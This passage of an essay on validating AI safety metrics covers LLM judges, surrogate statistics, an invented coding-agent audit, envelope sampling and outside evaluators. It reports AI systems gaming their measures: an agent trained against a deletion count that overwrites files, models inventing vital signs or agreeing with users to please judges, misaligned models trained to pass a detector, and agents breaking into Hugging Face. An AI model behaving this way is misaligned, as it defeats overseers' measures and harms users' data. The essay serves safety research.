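In 1,255 runs, the agents produced 722 tests that failed on the faulty program, as they should. Only 208 of these (28.8 percent) met the sealed endpoint. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. The agents were small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may do much better. Two of the seven software projects accounted for 91 percent of the successes.

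Yan and colleagues then asked AI judges to read the record of each run and rate the quality of the work. They tested whether the ratings helped predict success beyond what a developer already knows from the visible result and the cost of the run. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions from the visible result and cost alone reached 0.826.

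| Judge | Gain in AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, reasoning before it scored | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Only the largest judge clearly added information. A second family of models showed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.049 from a 27-billion-parameter judge and almost none from smaller ones. But simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, provided most of the same information as the largest judge. Once the prediction included those counts, the judge added only 0.020, with an interval that just includes zero.

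The experiment also shows how a judge can look better than it is. When the researchers included whether the test had failed on the faulty program in the largest judge's input, the judge's AUC when used alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831, mostly because it could repeat that result, which the developer already had.

This evidence is about individual outputs, so it can't show whether an agent that produces more failing tests would also produce more useful ones. An agent trained on the visible result might learn to write tests that always fail. The sealed endpoint would expose this, as long as nobody trained on it.

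### When part of the effect bypasses the score

Even with a sound method, a developer may fail to notice that a surrogate has stopped working. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compared seven methods of using early signals to estimate a slower outcome, mostly in simulated experiments. Two of the seven illustrate this problem.

The surrogate index learns how the early signal relates to the outcome in users whose outcomes have already arrived, then predicts the outcome for everyone. Prediction-powered inference makes the same predictions but also uses the known outcomes to correct for errors:

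estimate = effect in users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect in all users − predicted effect in users with known outcomes)

If the predictions are biased, the bias appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels on average. The weight λ is larger when the predictions are more informative.

When the surrogate was valid and outcomes were known for a fifth of 10,000 users, the index reduced the typical error by about two thirds compared with using the known outcomes alone. The corrected method reduced it by only about 30 percent. But the index's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 68 percent of the time when a fifth of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, and never when three fifths did. The corrected method's intervals remained accurate throughout.

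A large disagreement between the two methods is a sign that the surrogate has failed, but the index's intervals often become unreliable before the disagreement test is likely to detect the failure. With 10,000 users, the intervals became unreliable once about 9 percent of the effect bypassed the surrogate, but the test didn't detect the problem half the time until that share reached 37 percent. With 100,000 users, these thresholds were 3 and 16 percent, so even in the larger experiment there was a range where the intervals were unreliable and the test usually missed the problem.

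Chen found the same problem in real marketing data. In an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the surrogate was a visit to the shop's website and the outcome was a purchase. The emails also made visitors more likely to buy, an effect that counting visits misses. The index was off by 25 percent, but the warning appeared in only 11 percent of trials in which Chen hid most of the outcomes. In advertising data from 14 million people, the error was 49 percent, and the test usually detected it only in samples of around a million.

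Even the corrected method was less reliable when outcomes were rare. In samples of 30,000 people from the advertising data, its 95 percent intervals contained the target only 85 percent of the time. The group that saw no advertisements had only about two known purchases per sample. Serious harm from a chatbot could easily be rarer than those purchases.

### What a study of harm would need

The closest study so far is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. After each release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

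For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was correct 54 percent of the time. There were at most a few dozen such comparisons, but 54 percent is barely better than chance, a poor result for the kind of benchmark that companies use to decide on releases.

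Predicted and actual rates also correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The simulation's worst error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

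All of these figures count replies that an AI judged to be bad, and not every bad reply hurts someone. A study of harm would need dozens of past changes similar to the next change, each tested in a randomized live test with people judging the harm.

The hardest part is getting enough data. Suppose serious harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and past changes typically raised or lowered that rate by 30 percent. If people reviewed 50,000 conversations from before each change and 50,000 from after, they would find about five harmful ones in each set. A true R² of 0.6 would then look like 0.11, even if the safety score had no noise. With 500,000 conversations in each set it would look like 0.42, but reviewing 30 past changes would take 30 million human judgments. Reviewers could reduce the work by oversampling the conversations most likely to involve harm and reweighting the results, as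 Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures.

Companies also have little live data on the versions that failed their safety tests. Schultzberg shows that such gaps can make a surrogate look better than it is. In one example, a company ran A/B tests only on changes with above-average scores, and the noise correction turned a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent 1. Statisticians can correct the estimate if a company recorded exactly how it decided which versions to hold back. A company could also have the rejected versions reply to recorded conversations and ask people to judge the replies. This puts no users at risk, but it can't show what users would have done next.

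## How to design and audit a safety cost

A company with few past model changes to learn from can still design a safety cost carefully and check it against real harm. Suppose the company sells a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a customer's computer. The company defines the safety cost as the number of files the agent deletes without authorization. All figures for this agent are invented.

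The safest option is to deny the agent permission to delete such files. The company needs a cost only because some jobs, such as tidying up a large project, require broad access.

### From deletions to lost work

The company defines true harm as a task in which the agent causes someone to lose work or data they wanted to keep. It doesn't define true harm as unauthorized deletion because nobody minds losing a temporary file, and losing a month's work is serious even if the customer had authorized the agent to edit it.

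Next, the company traces how the agent's actions lead to the count and to the harm:

| What the agent does | Does the count rise? | Does anyone lose work? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a colleague's only copy of a report | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes an unneeded temporary file outside its folders | Yes | No |
| Overwrites a file with an empty one | No | Yes |
| Deletes needed data inside an authorized folder | No | Yes |
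| Erases rows from a database | No | Yes |
| Ignores a request to erase a former client's data | No | No, but it may break a privacy promise |

Overwriting deserves the most attention because pressure to delete less could increase it. An agent that deletes a file to finish a job can often overwrite the file instead. Database losses have no such link to deletions, so that pressure won't necessarily make them worse. The broken privacy promise falls outside the company's definition of harm, so it needs a separate measure.

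### Charging the agent only for harm it caused

Some files would have disappeared anyway, for example because the customer's own cleanup script was about to remove them. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) explains that counting unavoidable violations against an agent can destabilize training. The cost stays over budget whatever the agent does, so the penalty weight λ keeps rising.

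They instead compare the agent with a default policy, such as a vehicle braking as hard as it can. For a cost that is never negative, the idea is:

harm caused = max(0, cost with the agent − cost under the default policy)

Both costs are calculated under the same random events, such as the same slippery road, because comparing averages can hide harm. Suppose that on half of all days the default policy would lose one file and the agent loses none, and on the other half the reverse happens. Their average losses are equal, but the agent caused a loss on half of the days, so the average harm it caused is 0.5 files per day.

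Vaskov and colleagues tested this in two simulations. A rover trained with the new constraint caused harm in 2 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for the best method that penalized every violation. For a truck parking a trailer, the figures were 11 and 16 percent. These comparisons somewhat favor the new constraint, because they use its definition of harm. The constraint has two versions, and a different one did best in each simulation, while the other did about as well as the older methods. Training took 5 percent longer for the rover and 25 percent longer for the truck.

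For the coding agent, the default policy is to leave everything alone. The company can copy the customer's files, run the copy without the agent, and see which files disappear. This requires a faithful copy and a sensible default. If the default policy loses files, the agent can lose the same ones without penalty. If the default is to do nothing, the agent is also not penalized for ignoring the request to erase the client's data.

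### Deciding when to trust the count

Bone density was a good surrogate for most osteoporosis drugs but not for fluoride, so the company should specify which model changes it wants to judge by the count. It chooses new instructions for the same model and training directly against the count, and plans a separate audit for each. It excludes new tools, such as database access, because they create new ways to lose data.

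The audit measure has to be closer to the true harm than the count is. Before each audited task, software saves a snapshot of everything the agent can reach on the computer. Afterwards, a reviewer shows the owner of the files what changed and asks whether they lost anything they wanted to keep. Neither knows which version of the agent did the work, and the company keeps the answers out of training. Owners may not notice a loss for weeks, so the reviewer asks again after a month.

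The company randomly assigns tasks to the old or new version and audits 5,000 from each. Before starting, it writes down two conditions for continuing to use the count for that kind of change:

- The whole 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the rate of lost work must be below zero.
- Losses without a counted deletion must not clearly rise, even if total losses fall.

The second condition is an early warning. Partway through training, total losses may still be falling while losses the safety cost doesn't count are rising, and further training could then raise the total.

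If either condition fails, the company stops using the count to train or approve changes of that kind and returns to the old agent. If the old agent loses someone's work in 2 percent of tasks, a change that lowers this to 1.2 percent has about an 89 percent chance of meeting the first condition. The chance is only 48 percent for a change that lowers it to 1.5 percent, so the rule will reject many modest improvements.

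### One audit that passes and one that fails

The company tests both changes at the same time as the old agent. These are the invented results:

| | Old agent | New instructions | Trained against the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted deletions per 1,000 tasks | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Audited tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tasks in which someone lost work | 100 | 60 | 110 |
| – with a counted deletion | 70 | 30 | 5 |
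| – without one | 30 | 30 | 105 |
| Change in the rate of lost work, in percentage points (95% interval) | | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) | +0.2 (−0.4 to +0.8) |

The new instructions pass. The count fell by 60 percent, lost work fell by 40 percent, and uncounted losses stayed the same. One model change doesn't show that the count will predict the effect of the next set of instructions, so the company still needs random audits of later changes.

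The trained agent fails both conditions. Its count is a quarter of that with the new instructions, so a company that looked only at the count would have chosen it. But uncounted losses more than tripled, and the snapshots show that most of them came from overwritten files. The interval for total losses includes small reductions, so an engineer might ask for another 5,000 tasks. The company fixed the sample size in advance to rule out such extensions.

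The company can add overwriting to the count, but the revised count is a new safety cost and needs its own audit on new tasks. If engineers kept adjusting the count until it matched these 15,000 tasks, they would learn little from the match about how the count performs on other tasks.

### Combining human reviews with a cheap measure

At ten minutes per task, the reviews take 2,500 hours. An AI reviewer could read every snapshot for much less, but it would make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, can correct for them, and Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, developed a more precise version of it. For a simple rate, it amounts to:

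harm rate = average of (true harm − predicted harm) over reviewed tasks + average predicted harm over all tasks

Ji and colleagues add a step called recalibration, which uses the human reviews to turn the AI's raw output into a better prediction.

Suppose the old agent completed 50,000 tasks, including the 5,000 that people reviewed. Of those 5,000, the AI reviewer flagged 200, and people found lost work in 80 of the flagged tasks and 20 of the other 4,800. A flagged task therefore has a 40 percent chance of lost work, and an unflagged task has a chance of about 0.4 percent. If the AI flagged 1,820 of all 50,000 tasks, the predicted number with lost work is about 929, or 1.86 percent. The first average in the formula, which corrects for bias, is zero here because the predictions were fitted to the same reviewed tasks. With more flexible methods, the researchers fit the predictions on some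 reviewed tasks and apply them to others.

This estimate is about as precise as one from 6,900 human reviews. The gain is modest because the AI reviewer missed a fifth of the losses, and most of its flags were false alarms.

Ji and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the combined estimate is never less precise than one from human reviews alone, even if the recalibration is poor. But people must review a random sample of tasks, and very rare harms can make the confidence intervals unreliable. The company should also recalibrate separately for each version of the agent, in case the AI reviewer is worse at detecting one version's losses.

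### Envelope sampling

The overwriting problem appeared only after the company had trained the agent. The company could find such problems earlier by labeling some outputs by hand and repairing the count before training, but it has to choose which outputs to label. If the existing agent overwrites a needed file in one task in 1,000, a random sample of 200 tasks will miss the problem 82 percent of the time, and training can then make the overwriting common.

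Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a method called envelope sampling. They assume that training against a score multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where β measures optimization pressure. They prove this bound for a score that developers have repaired with human labels:

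loss from training on the repaired score ≤ (β ÷ 2) × coverage × error

The loss is how far the trained model falls short of one trained on the true reward, after subtracting the usual KL penalty. The error is the variance of the difference between the repaired score and the true reward, over the outputs the labeled sample is drawn from. Coverage is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability of being selected for labeling. It is very large when training makes an output common that the labeled sample almost never includes.

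Nobody knows in advance exactly what training will produce. Envelope sampling therefore computes the highest probability that each output could reach after training on any score within a certain distance of the current one. It selects outputs for labeling in proportion to those probabilities, which minimizes the worst-case coverage. In practice, the developer trains a copy of the model against the flawed score, draws outputs from it, and keeps the rarer ones more often.

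In one experiment, a small language model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. The researchers used eight labeled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained the model against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent when the eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0 percent when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger language model provided the labels and the final evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show how physicians would have judged the notes.

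The other experiment used trivia questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge that rewarded agreeing with the user. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time, but optimizing it against the judge raised this to 37.7 percent. The error rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels from ordinary sampling, but was 2.1 percent with the same number from envelope sampling. The researchers calculated the effect of training in this experiment instead of actually training the model.

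The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's score, which developers usually can't verify, but the practical advice seems sound. The coding company could train a disposable copy of its agent against the count, on a computer with no real customer files, and ask people to label what the copy does. If half of the copy's tasks involved harmful overwriting, a random sample of eight labeled tasks would almost certainly include an example. The company would still need the audit, because envelope sampling selects unusual outputs and so doesn't directly measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

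### Which measures to train on and which to hold back

Training an AI system against a monitor can lower the monitor's readings without ending the behavior it is meant to detect. The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses this risk to argue for keeping a good safety test out of training.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 models a company might train are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, so 9 of each kind pass. If the company uses the test only to discard models that fail, a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the company instead trains models to pass the test, that chance would probably be about 10 percent, according to the essay, because training would mainly turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass.

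Holding the test back is expensive because only 18 of 100 models pass, so the company would need to train between five and six on average to get one that does. It also works poorly when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If only 1 percent of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. And if all the company's training methods share a flaw, trying more of them won't help.

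A commenter on the essay objects that training on a test may also increase the share of models that are aligned. If it raised that share from 10 to 60 percent, a model would have a 60 percent chance of being aligned even if every model passed, which is better than 50 percent. The choice therefore depends on whether training improves the models more than it weakens the test, which developers usually don't know in advance. They could find out by training small models against one measure and checking whether independent measures also improve.

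For the coding agent, it makes sense to train on the count, including overwriting, and hold back the owners' answers for audits. The count is available immediately after every action, while the answers are slow to collect but measure the harm more directly. But the agent then never learns from the company's best evidence. The company could train on the answers once an audit is over, but training might then favor losses that owners don't notice, so the company would need another way to find those.

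Keeping the answers out of training is also not enough if the company audits ten versions and releases whichever one passes. The essay acknowledges that developers can overfit to a held-out test this way, though it describes this as a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

### What to report

Medical researchers have checklists for reporting trials that use surrogates. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, cover the plan that researchers write before a trial. The same team's *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024) covers the published results. The checklists have nine and eleven items, many of which overlap, and most of them apply to AI with little change:

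| What medical researchers should report | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The surrogate and the outcome it replaces | Counted deletions, in place of lost work |
| Why they used a surrogate | The count is immediate, while asking an owner takes ten minutes |
| Which other surrogates they considered | All file changes, which the company rejected because most are harmless |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid, and for which interventions | One audit passed for new instructions and one failed for training against the count |
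| Whether the sample size depends on the smallest surrogate effect that predicts a benefit | No, because the company has audited too few changes to estimate that effect |
| Results for each part of a combined measure | Deletions and overwritten files, separately |
| Whether the study could detect other harms | Snapshots miss remote servers, and reviewers ask about losses for only one month |
| Plans to check the true outcome later | Random audits of future changes |
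| What participants knew about the surrogate | Customers learned before the test that the company was using the count to judge safety |
| Who can use the data | Outside researchers can request anonymized results |

Asking which other surrogates researchers considered makes it harder for them to pick the one that looks best. An AI developer should also report whether the audit measure influenced training or selection, and how many versions it tried before the one it reports.

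The checklists require researchers to describe what they did, but not to improve the design. Even so, they could improve reporting a lot. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 whose main outcome was a surrogate. Researchers discussed whether the surrogate was valid in only 37 of them. Manyara and colleagues also couldn't find a good example of researchers telling participants that a trial relied on a surrogate.

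They also recommend recording the true outcome even when it isn't the main one. By doing this, researchers in the BELLINI trial discovered that venetoclax was shortening lives and stopped the trial early.

### Outside assessors

Companies usually audit their own safety costs, so they can choose a lenient measure or leave out bad results. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

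Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, own no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

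On November 5 METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions marked in the text.

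On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Transluce's project is the closest to an audit of a safety cost. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and reward hacking.

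Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. They will examine models during training and internal use as well as in tests. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some dangerous behavior appears much earlier. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

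The access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the program doesn't fulfill the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and the voluntary start.

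Others doubt this kind of arrangement can work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but a group without legal authority can still find and publish a bad result.

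An assessor of the coding agent would need to choose which tasks to audit, see the snapshots, and publish the number of tasks in which someone lost work. That number wouldn't reveal customers' files or the company's training methods, so the company could agree in advance never to redact it.
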